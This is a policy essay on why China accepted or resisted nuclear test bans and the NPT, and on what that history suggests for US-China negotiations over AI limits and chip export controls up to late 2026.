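In October 2025 Trump threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

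On 17 February, Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at the Lop Nur test site. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, but independent experts did not immediately agree.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball calls the data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations inconclusive. Seismologists may be unable to tell whether an event this small was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined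 satellite images of Lop Nur and found nothing that proved or disproved the charge. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that no other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February. The United States may have secret evidence, but Trump's administration also opposes the CTBT, and a Chinese test would help to justify an American one.

In China's first response, its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, rejected American "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the alleged test, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Beijing later denied the test outright. It also accused the Americans of seeking a pretext to resume their own tests, according to Newser's *US Says Nuclear Tests by China, Russia Compel It to Act* (2026).

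China has far less test data than the United States and is building new weapons, so it had a plausible motive for small secret tests, but that is not evidence that it conducted any. If it did, it broke the strict rule it had formally proposed in Geneva in the 1990s.

The CTBT allows short-notice inspections to investigate an event like this, but only once it is in force. In 1996 China bargained hard over how many votes should be needed to send inspectors. No such vote can be held yet, partly because China and the United States have not ratified the treaty. Kimball suggests that the nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime.

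Chinese and American officials have discussed the allegation quietly during 2026 on the sidelines of other meetings. By October the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits would break sharply with China's usual secrecy.

### Capability before reassurance

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American and Chinese experts mean different things by arms control. The American idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower feared that the other might strike first and so might be tempted to attack before it did. Both had large forces, so they could reduce this danger with hotlines, notices of missile launches and regular talks, and later with equal limits.

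China was always the weaker side, and it learned about arms control mainly from the test bans of 1963 and 1996. It was far behind the superpowers in testing when each ban was agreed. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, says this history led Chinese officials to conclude that the superpowers make rules once they have what they need. Wu describes the resulting arms control tradition as protecting military modernisation, putting capabilities ahead of reassurance and keeping a high level of secrecy.

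Secrecy makes sense for a small force because an enemy who knows the number and location of its missiles can plan to destroy them all. The white paper therefore says openness about intentions matters most, and its main example is the no-first-use pledge, which does not help an American planner who doubts it.

Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, traces the same mistrust to the way each side judges aggression. Chinese analysts ask whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. They see the United States as the aggressor because it keeps the option of first use and plans to limit the damage an enemy could do to it. American strategists expect any nuclear power to use its weapons for coercion, and think China might threaten to use them if it were losing a conventional war. Each government regards its own forces as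 a response to the other's. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon and recommends that both sides first examine how their own policies look from outside.

Wu criticises both governments. He wants China to recognise that it and the other nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. But he thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept this until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. He also thinks American pressure only confirms their view of arms control as a political weapon. He recommends that Washington restrain its offensive and defensive programmes and acknowledge that China can retaliate. Many American officials would regard this as rewarding China for building more weapons.

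### How well a simple rule fits

Much of the record shows China accepting limits once its own force is secure and refusing those that would keep it in an inferior position. It gave up atmospheric tests after it learned to test underground, joined the NPT, which did not cap its arsenal, and now rejects numerical limits while it is far behind the United States and Russia. Its refusal to join the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also fits this pattern, since it would be the only nuclear power disarming under the treaty.

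The CTBT does not fit this rule well. It preserved an enormous American lead in test data, and China signed it when, by Zhang's account, its force was ill-suited to deterring the United States. The rule could still hold if China considered its force secure because it did not yet regard the United States as its main adversary. But "secure" would then depend on what Chinese leaders believed about their enemies, and an outsider could not apply the rule without knowing those beliefs.

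The rule also fails to explain China's reluctance to discuss reducing nuclear risks. A hotline or a launch notice doesn't limit warheads, so it wouldn't leave either side inferior. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia, even though Russia's arsenal is much larger, and it notified several countries before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The size of the US arsenal therefore cannot be the only reason China is reluctant to discuss such measures with the United States. Political hostility and China's habit of secrecy also seem to matter.

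China's failure to ratify the CTBT also fits the rule poorly, because ratification would add almost nothing to the restraint China says it already observes. The rule does not cover China's export controls either, because they limit what Chinese companies sell, not what the army can build.

If the rule holds for warhead numbers, China should become more willing to negotiate as its new missiles make its deterrent more secure. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen may be an early sign of that. But Wu reports that China's nuclear establishment still worries about the future capabilities of American weapons and missile defences, and Zhang expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on what the United States builds. Even if Beijing considers its force sufficient in 2030, it may change its mind once Golden Dome is working.

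## Which changes made restraint acceptable

China exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1964, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state when the NPT opened in 1968, and took its seat at the United Nations in 1971. It joined the NPT in 1992 and signed the CTBT in 1996. Scholars offer five main explanations for its growing acceptance of limits. China may have acquired a deterrent it considered secure, or it may have wanted status and recognition. Other governments may have pressured and rewarded it. Chinese specialists may have changed how they thought about arms control, or Chinese leaders may have worried about the country's image. Several of these explanations could be true, but each would have led China to accept limits at a different time, so the dates offer a way to test them.

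| Treaty | China's capability at the time | Part in the drafting | Rank the text gave it | What it cost China | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTBT, 1963 | No tested weapon | None | Ordinary member, without the founders' veto over amendments | Open-air tests, including the first one it was preparing | Rejected it and never joined |
| NPT, 1968 | In 1968, tested fission and hydrogen bombs; in 1992, a small arsenal with intercontinental missiles | None | Nuclear-weapon state, with a veto over amendments | Freedom to export without safeguards or help others build weapons | Refused for almost 24 years, then acceded in March 1992 |
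| CTBT, 1996 | A small arsenal and 45 tests | Full member of the negotiations | Same duties as every other member | All further nuclear tests, and so much of its confidence in new designs | Signed on the first day; has not ratified |

China's part in drafting the treaties is a better guide to how quickly it accepted them than the limits they imposed. It signed the CTBT, the only one of the three it had helped write, on the day it opened for signature, even though that treaty ended its testing. The NPT did not limit China's arsenal, yet China stayed out of it for almost 24 years. But the CTBT is a single case, and much else had changed by 1996, including the end of the Cold War.

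### A deterrent of its own

The simplest explanation is that China accepted restraint once it could retaliate. A country that can retaliate gives up much less by accepting a test ban than a country without a tested bomb, whose defence the ban would threaten. Wu comes close to this view when he describes a Chinese tradition of putting capability ahead of reassurance. The Chinese government said in July 1996 that it had an effective force and would stop testing. If this explanation is right, each commitment should have come soon after an advance in the weapons programme.

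The end of Chinese testing is consistent with the idea that China accepted restraint once it had a secure deterrent. China gave up open-air tests after it had learned to test underground, and gave up all tests after a last series in the 1990s. Joining the NPT does not fit this explanation, because the treaty let China keep its weapons and so did not require it to have a secure deterrent first. Having a bomb also did not make China more willing to join the PTBT, which it rejected again in June 1966, after three tests.

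It is also hard to predict when China will feel secure. Gill and Medeiros note that in the early 1980s China said it would consider joining talks on strategic weapons once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988, when the two governments were negotiating cuts of about that size, China had dropped the figure and was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. Chinese officials may have concluded that half of a very large arsenal would still threaten a small one. Or they may not have wanted numerical limits at all, and kept the condition only while the two countries seemed unlikely to meet it.

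### Status and recognition

Chen Yi's remark about first-class powers suggests another motive. In *Ascending Order* (2022), the political scientist Mukherjee tries to explain why rising powers sometimes accept agreements that put them at a material disadvantage. The book opens in August 1993, when the Conference on Disarmament decided to negotiate a complete test ban and China seemed the country most likely to obstruct it.

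Rohan Mukherjee assumes that rising powers want wealth, security and recognition as equals from the great powers that run the international order. In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he says that whether a rising power cooperates with an institution depends on the institution's openness and procedural fairness. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of its leaders, and procedural fairness means that it treats the newcomer without bias relative to the great powers. He expects a rising power to protest against or undermine an institution that is closed and unfair. He counts the NPT among the relatively open and fair institutions in which China now cooperates.

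This theory accounts well for the PTBT, whose three founders gave themselves a veto that China could never have had, and for the CTBT, which China helped to negotiate and which bound the other nuclear powers too. The NPT is harder for the theory to explain, because the articles that gave China its rank and its veto were the same in 1968 as in 1992, so the treaty was as open and fair to China when it refused as when it joined. Mukherjee judges fairness from China's point of view, which could have changed while the text did not, but then his theory needs a separate explanation for that change.

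International recognition also fits the dates poorly. If China had been waiting for other states to accept its government, it should have joined the NPT soon after it took over the UN seat in 1971, or at the latest after the United States recognised it in 1979. France, which the treaty also classed as a nuclear-weapon state, had no rival government and still stayed out until 1992.

In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) draw on social identity theory, a psychological theory about how people get self-esteem from the groups they belong to. They argue that states, like other groups, want an identity that is both positive and distinctive. An Air University Press review of their later book describes three ways to pursue one. A state can imitate higher-ranking states in the hope of being accepted (social mobility), try to equal or beat them (social competition), or present a supposed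 weakness as a strength (social creativity).

China's accession to the NPT looks like social mobility, since China adopted a rule that the established powers had written. Its signing of the CTBT is harder to classify. In *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief on the same research, Larson and Shevchenko say that China competed for prestige in the 1990s, partly through missile tests in the Taiwan Strait, and turned to more cooperative methods when this failed. China signed the CTBT six months after the last of those missile tests, in March 1996. States may well compete in one field while conforming in another, but if China did both in the same year, the theory gives little help in predicting which it would choose.

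The accounts also differ on whether China's status was rising or falling. Zhan connects the accession with China's rising international status after the Cold War. Larson and Shevchenko start from the damage to its status in 1989, when the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing. Both descriptions are partly true, because China's economic weight was growing while its reputation in the West was at its lowest for years. But status alone cannot explain the accession if both a rise and a fall can lead a country to join a treaty.

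One reading is that the decisive change took place among the countries whose good opinion China wanted. In 1968 China presented itself as the defender of countries without nuclear weapons. Joining the United States and the Soviet Union as a nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called an indenture, would have embarrassed it in front of them. By 1991 many of those countries, including Tanzania, belonged to the treaty. China's legal status had not changed, but it could now use that status without offending the governments it claimed to speak for.

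### Pressure and rewards

Medeiros makes the fullest case for outside influence in his 2002 dissertation. He argues that American rewards and penalties drew China's attention to the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, encouraged it to join agreements, and forced it to comply with some of them. American influence also depended on how far China's leaders accepted a particular rule, whether its ministries could carry it out, and what else the government wanted from its foreign policy. If he is right, Chinese promises should follow American threats or offers, and weaken when relations with the United States deteriorate.

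China's missile exports followed the same pattern. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) describes a bargain of the late 1980s in which China agreed not to sell intermediate-range missiles and the United States offered to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. China made further promises about missiles in 1991, 1994 and 2000, each time after the United States had imposed or threatened sanctions. It made its 1997 promise about Iran as part of an exchange for the long-delayed nuclear cooperation agreement. China also withdrew cooperation when relations worsened. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which NATO said was an accident, China suspended almost all its talks with the United States on these subjects until July 2000.

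Medeiros argues that two changes abroad were necessary for China to join the NPT, and "possibly sufficient". The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to reduce their weapons, which answered China's main objection and was especially important in winning over the Chinese military. Developing countries also increasingly supported the treaty. He gives less weight to China's wish to escape its isolation after 1989, which he writes played "a very limited role" and probably explains only the timing. By early 1990 China had already decided to attend the treaty's review conference that year, which it had never done before.

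Rewards and penalties also do not explain well why China signed the CTBT. Japan suspended grants in protest at Chinese tests but did not cut its much larger loans, and the United States neither paid China to sign nor threatened to punish it for refusing. In the 1950s and 1960s, when China wanted little from Washington, American threats had helped drive it to build the bomb. Rewards and penalties worked best on exports, where a company's profit was at stake and the United States had something China wanted more than that profit.

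### Learning and adaptation

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, distinguishes two ways a government's policy can change. In adaptation, leaders keep their goals and their beliefs about how the world works, and change only their tactics in response to new circumstances. They might join the NPT, for example, because staying out has become embarrassing. In learning, their beliefs change, so they might join because they have come to think that each new nuclear state makes every country less safe, including their own.

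On the day it signs, a government that has only adapted to pressure may look the same as one that has learned. Once the pressure has gone, the first is likely to look for a way round the agreement, while the second should keep to it and may go further on its own.

The argument that learning made restraint acceptable to China rests mainly on the country's arms control specialists. In the early 1980s Stanford University began hosting researchers from Chinese foreign-policy and military institutes, and Princeton and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, later ran similar programmes. The visitors then went home, where they taught students and advised ministries. Medeiros estimates that by about 2000 China had three to four times as many arms control experts as 20 years earlier. If these specialists changed Chinese policy, new ideas should have appeared among them first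 and in government decisions some years later.

The order of events fits fairly well. The two earliest openly published Chinese articles on the NPT that Medeiros knows of date from 1988 and 1990, shortly before China joined the treaty. Zou Yunhua, the army officer who later helped negotiate the CTBT, wrote the second. Li Bin, who had told American visitors in 1993 that the United States should stop testing first, also went on to work on the CTBT. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he was a physicist at the Beijing weapons institute, held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton, and joined China's delegation in 1996.

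Knowing more about arms control did not always make Chinese specialists favour more of it. In 1998 China's leaders agreed with President Clinton that the two countries would not aim nuclear weapons at each other, and promised to study joining an agreement on missile exports. According to Medeiros, China's senior arms control officials had opposed both steps. More recently, the diplomat in Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy* praised the growth of China's arms control team from nothing, but wanted to revise the policy the team had spent decades defending.

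Military writing shows even less sign of learning. *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (Johnston 1996) draws on books and journals that circulated only inside the Chinese government and armed forces. Many of the writers favoured what Johnston calls limited deterrence, which requires enough weapons of different kinds to fight a low-level nuclear war and stop it from escalating. A minimum deterrent needs only to survive an attack and destroy some cities, and none of the restricted sources he cites explicitly endorsed one. Johnston concluded, in the year China signed the CTBT, that China still had the will to modernise its nuclear forces and could make them two to three times larger.

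Nearly 30 years later, Wu was still urging China to begin "nuclear learning". He thought its core beliefs about arms control had not yet changed, and the growth of its arsenal since 2019 also suggests this. Some specialists did learn, and they gave the Foreign Ministry better arguments, but the government as a whole seems mostly to have adapted its behavior without changing those beliefs.

### Praise, shame and isolation

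A government can also change its conduct for the sake of its image, without changing its beliefs about security and without material reward. Johnston, in *Social States*, examines China's part in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and describes three ways in which membership can change a state's behaviour:

- In mimicking, a newcomer copies what other members do because it does not yet know how else to behave.
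- In social influence, members praise conduct they approve of and criticise conduct they do not, and the newcomer conforms to gain the praise or avoid the criticism.
- In persuasion, the newcomer's officials come to believe that the other members are right.

Only persuasion produces learning in the full sense. Social influence can make a government conform in public without changing what its officials think.

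Social influence works because governments want the respect of groups they belong to or want to join. After China took its seat at the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its diplomats had to defend its positions in front of other delegations, which could compare what China said with what it did. Praise improved the standing of both the country and its diplomats, while criticism made both uncomfortable. In Johnston's account, this effect grows with the size of the audience and how much the state cares about its opinion, and is greatest when the state is alone, because no one else shares the blame.

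Johnston looks for cases in which China cooperated although nobody offered it a reward and cooperation did some harm to its relative power. The CTBT is an important one. Such cases help test whether shame matters apart from any material loss, since governments may want a good reputation only because it brings them trade, loans and allies.

Johnston's theory predicts that China would change its policy after it joined the relevant institutions, especially when it became isolated within them. Both decisions fit this. Ten weeks after France's change of course left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the NPT, China announced that it would join. Six months after France's last test left China as the only one still testing, China stopped too. India's example showed the risk of refusing. The UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT by 158 votes to three, and India was fiercely criticised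 for opposing it, according to *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, a commentary in The Strategist. The commentary argues that China's stubbornness deserved more of the blame for the treaty's failure to enter into force.

The theory also has to explain why shame had so little effect in 1963. More than 90 countries had signed the PTBT by late September, and China tested a bomb the following year anyway. China had no seat at the United Nations or at the Geneva disarmament talks, so it did not have to defend itself there. It expected many Asians and Africans to admire its defiance, and some did. It also needed its first test far more than it needed any single test in 1996.

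China has met other governments' expectations more readily when doing so required little of it. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, a group in which Asian and Pacific governments discuss security, encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policies, as many already did. China issued a white paper on arms control three months later, but Gill and Medeiros found little in it that China had not already made public. China also reported its arms trade to a UN register for several years, but it put its claim to Taiwan ahead of its reputation for openness and stopped reporting in protest because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan.

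The chapter *Coercive Engagement* accepts that the CTBT harmed China's position and that nobody paid China to sign, but rejects the idea that China had absorbed new norms. It argues that the United States and its allies held Chinese leaders to their public commitments, so that the leaders could not continue the old policy without contradicting themselves. Some scholars call this mechanism rhetorical entrapment, and it does not require leaders to want praise.

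China's earlier statements on testing could have trapped its leaders into signing in 1996, because refusing the finished treaty would have been very hard to explain. China had included an end to all tests in its 1963 proposal, and in October 1993 it had promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996. The chapter's own examples are China's talk of a "peaceful rise" and "peaceful development", but Chinese leaders did not make "peaceful rise" a slogan until 2003, too late to affect the 1996 decision.

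China has not always acted on its stated positions, however. It stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons after demanding such a ban for more than 50 years. No other nuclear-armed state joined either, so China was not alone in refusing. This suggests that China's past statements constrain it mainly when the other nuclear powers have already accepted a limit.

Isolation may not be enough to make China accept a limit. It is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that has not announced an end to producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. Concern for its image has helped persuade China to accept limits that were painful but bearable, but so far has not made it give up anything its leaders considered essential.

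### The years between rank and accession

China joined the NPT more than 27 years after its first nuclear test, almost 24 years after the treaty recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state, and more than 20 years after it entered the United Nations. The bomb and the treaty status made accession possible. If China had not tested before 1967, it could have joined only by giving up its weapons, which its leaders would hardly have accepted. But even together, these three gains were not enough, and other changes had to make joining attractive.

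Some of those changes took place abroad. The American and Soviet agreements of the late 1980s fit the timing of China's shift well, because the closed debate in Beijing began in late 1987 or early 1988, around the time the two superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Developing countries' support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits less well, because most of them had joined by the mid-1980s and China could have followed several years earlier.

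Politics inside China may explain much of the remaining delay. Most of these theories treat a country as a single decision-maker weighing benefits and drawbacks. Joining the NPT in 1984 would have had few drawbacks for the Chinese state, but abandoning Mao's position on the treaty could have hurt Deng Xiaoping politically before his authority was secure.

China's past statements may also explain why it took so much longer to join the NPT than to sign the CTBT, although the NPT restricted it less. China had called the NPT a fraud or a conspiracy for two decades, and joining meant publicly reversing that position. It had attacked the 1963 test ban for leaving out underground tests, so Chinese leaders could present signing the CTBT, which banned all tests, as the success of an old demand, even though the military thought the ban came too soon.

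China may also have put off joining the NPT for longer because membership would have made its help for Pakistan's bomb illegal. But no public document shows that anyone in Beijing made this connection, and the help continued after China joined, with the sale of ring magnets in the mid-1990s.

### Was the talk of status a cover?

A sceptic could say that China never cared much about status or world opinion. On this view, China used talk of responsibility and world trends as respectable cover while it finished its arsenal, then gave up tests it no longer needed.

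The best evidence for this comes from the weapons programme. According to a 2015 study from NDU Press, the publisher of the American National Defense University, a Chinese effort to make warheads smaller ran from 1990 to 1996, the year China stopped testing. The work was urgent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, because China's existing warheads were too large and heavy for the road-mobile intercontinental missile that later became the backbone of its force. Chinese designers needed more time than the Americans and Russians to complete their tests, and China stopped testing after them.

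These dates also cast doubt on what Chinese scientists told their American visitors in June 1993, that they needed a few more tests for safer explosives. By then the programme to shrink the warheads had been running for about three years. Safety may have been part of the same work, but it was probably not the only reason for the remaining tests.

The weapons programme did shape the timetable, but completing a series of tests did not oblige China to promise never to test again. In 1996 the army still wanted to continue testing, and Chinese designers had far less data than the Americans. When the US Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, China had a convenient excuse to abandon its restraint but did not openly do so. If China has the most to gain from new tests, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' title suggests, it has also given up the most by not holding them, which is another reason to take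 its restraint seriously.

A sceptic would find it harder to dismiss China's accession to the NPT as a cover for improving its weapons. The treaty did not limit those weapons, so China could have kept improving them just as freely outside it, as it had since 1964.

The sceptic's argument also supports part of Johnston's, because a government needs a cover only if it cares what others would think without one. Both sides can therefore agree that Chinese leaders cared how other countries saw them. They disagree about whether this concern ever led China to give up a weapon, a test or an export that it wanted and could otherwise have had.

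The best evidence on why China accepted a test ban would probably be which tests the army still wanted in 1996. If the laboratories had a list of tests for 1990 to 1996 and completed it, the leaders gave up only tests that nobody had yet planned. If some tests on the list never took place, including the one that China reportedly cancelled in the autumn of 1995, then international opinion or the treaty made the programme give up tests it had planned. Records of the leaders' private discussions would help too. If they told one another in 1996 that China must not be the last country testing, they meant what they said about image. If they spoke only of whether the new warhead worked, there would be a much stronger case that China stopped because it had finished the tests it needed.

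China's later conduct is further evidence of whether it had learned or only adapted, because nobody can shame a government for something nobody sees. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford 2026) quotes the American charge that the Chinese army disguised nuclear explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". The public evidence has not settled whether any such explosion took place. If one did, China valued the appearance of restraint enough to hide a test but not enough to forgo it, as one would expect of a government that had only adapted. If none did, China has kept a promise that limits its weapons development for 30 years, even though it had some chance of conducting the smallest explosions undetected.

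### What the closed archives leave unknown

Historians have a record of what Zhou Enlai and Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador in August 1963, but no comparable record of how China's leaders decided in 1991 to join the NPT, or how they decided to sign the CTBT in 1996. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on Chinese nuclear policy, describes the leadership's inner deliberations as "only barely perceptible" and bases its conclusions on what China bought, how it deployed its missiles and how it behaved in arms control. This method is sensible for studying strategy but less useful for explaining why China's arms control behaviour changed, because that behaviour is both the evidence and the thing to be explained.

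Many scholars have relied on interviews instead. Medeiros's statement that superpower reductions won over the Chinese military is based on a conversation with one senior military expert in Beijing in May 2000, nine years after the decision. Officials who talk to foreign researchers are also an unusual group. Many worked for the Foreign Ministry or attended international meetings, and their profession gave them reason to believe that diplomacy and reputation had mattered. Weapons designers and generals who thought otherwise spoke to foreigners less often. Interviews may therefore exaggerate the importance of concern for image.

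Johnston's restricted military sources correct some of this bias, but he acknowledges that they may not reflect classified doctrine. One of them, a journal restricted to officers of regimental rank and above, published very few articles on nuclear strategy from 1974 to 1987, apart from some on how to meet a Soviet attack. The important papers may have been secret, or China may have had little worked-out doctrine to write down.

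Until the Chinese government opens its records, nobody outside it can say how many tests the laboratories had planned, who overruled the army in 1996, or whether anyone mentioned Pakistan when the leaders discussed the NPT. The dates can rule out some simple explanations, such as that China joined the NPT because it had a bomb or legal status as a nuclear-weapon state, since it had both more than 20 years before it joined. But they can't show how much weight Li Peng or Jiang Zemin gave to security compared with China's reputation.

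## 2023 to 2026: what the nuclear case suggests about limits on AI

### What China says about AI

At a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced China's proposals for governing artificial intelligence. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies". The text does not mention the United States, but a day earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to keep two more processors by the American chip designer Nvidia from China, as International Business Times reported. Developers need thousands of such chips to train an advanced AI model.

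The complaint about monopoly dates back to 1963, when the Chinese government accused the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had negotiated the PTBT, of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". China's remedy then was for every country to give up nuclear weapons, whereas in 2023 it said that every country should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that developers should share their models openly. Either remedy would remove the leader's advantage, which suited China because it was behind. The restrictions China objected to also differed, since the PTBT would have limited its weapons programme only if it had joined, while American export controls limit its AI companies whether it agrees or not.

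China was also much more willing to join talks than it had been in 1963. Two weeks after Xi's announcement, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks that 28 countries, including the United States, adopted at a summit in England. Its ambassador had already sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative supports discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls for testing based on risk and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not propose outside checks on whether countries comply.

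China toned down its language in July 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but does not accuse anyone of monopoly. It calls the UN the main channel for governance, supports a new UN scientific panel on AI, and suggests that leading countries recognise one another's safety assessments. Premier Li Qiang was blunter at the conference that published the plan. He warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, according to the news report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

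A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the organisation China had sought, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its declared aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" does not oblige any member to limit what it builds. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places the organisation outside the UN system. This is in tension with China's view of the UN as the main channel for AI governance, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. He said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

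At the opening of the conference the next day, Xi (2026) said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned against "new historical injustice". He objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Xi was speaking for developing countries as well as for China, as Chinese leaders had when they attacked the NPT in 1968. The only alternative China could offer then was a world summit that nobody else would convene, but by 2026 it was hosting an institution with members and a founding agreement.

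### Chip controls and the call for a slowdown

In September 2026 China repeated its old accusation of monopoly, this time about AI. Three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry replied that distillation was normal practice and that the United States was pursuing a "computing power monopoly". The ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered talks based on equality.

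Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend. Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

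The next day a commentary from the state-run Global Times, carried in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), said that under Amodei's plan the United States would first choke off China's supplies to widen the gap, then negotiate a joint slowdown on its own conditions. The commentator concluded that the real purpose was to contain Chinese AI with technical barriers and a monopoly on rules, and to preserve American hegemony. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a Chinese expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

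The commentary describes the main terms of the proposal correctly, as the Chinese government did with the PTBT. Amodei did want to keep the American lead while negotiating a slowdown, but that does not make his concern about safety a pretext. Kennedy wanted the test ban partly to stop the Chinese bomb, and fallout was still dangerous. One weakness in the comparison with 1963 is that Amodei runs a company and his government did not adopt his plan. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down the calls for a slowdown.

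The Chinese government was more restrained than the newspaper. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The next day, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, which classifies the risks and recommends countermeasures. China agreed that the danger was real but disputed who should set the limits and on what terms.

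Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, described the problem as Beijing might see it. If the United States wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to the chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The Soviet Union had put China in a similar position in 1959, when it withheld a sample bomb for the sake of its test-ban talks. China then built the bomb without help. It may respond to American export controls meant to slow its AI in the same way, by learning to make the chips itself.

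Some Chinese engineers also mistrust American companies. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and thought that everyone should have it cheaply. But he also called the competition a "cruel arms race" that he had joined because other companies would carry on without him. One blog post is little evidence of government policy, but it does suggest that some Chinese developers might welcome a limit if they believed it would also stop their American rivals.

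Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This partly reversed the two governments' positions of 1963, when Washington promoted an international limit on nuclear testing and Beijing refused it.

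But Xi did not offer to limit Chinese AI. The clearest result came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement resembles China's no-first-use pledge. It requires little sacrifice, outsiders can't verify it, and it leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. The dispute over chips continued. The United States had tightened its restrictions again just before the summit (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the large questions the leaders left unsettled.

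### Proposals that borrow from nuclear weapons

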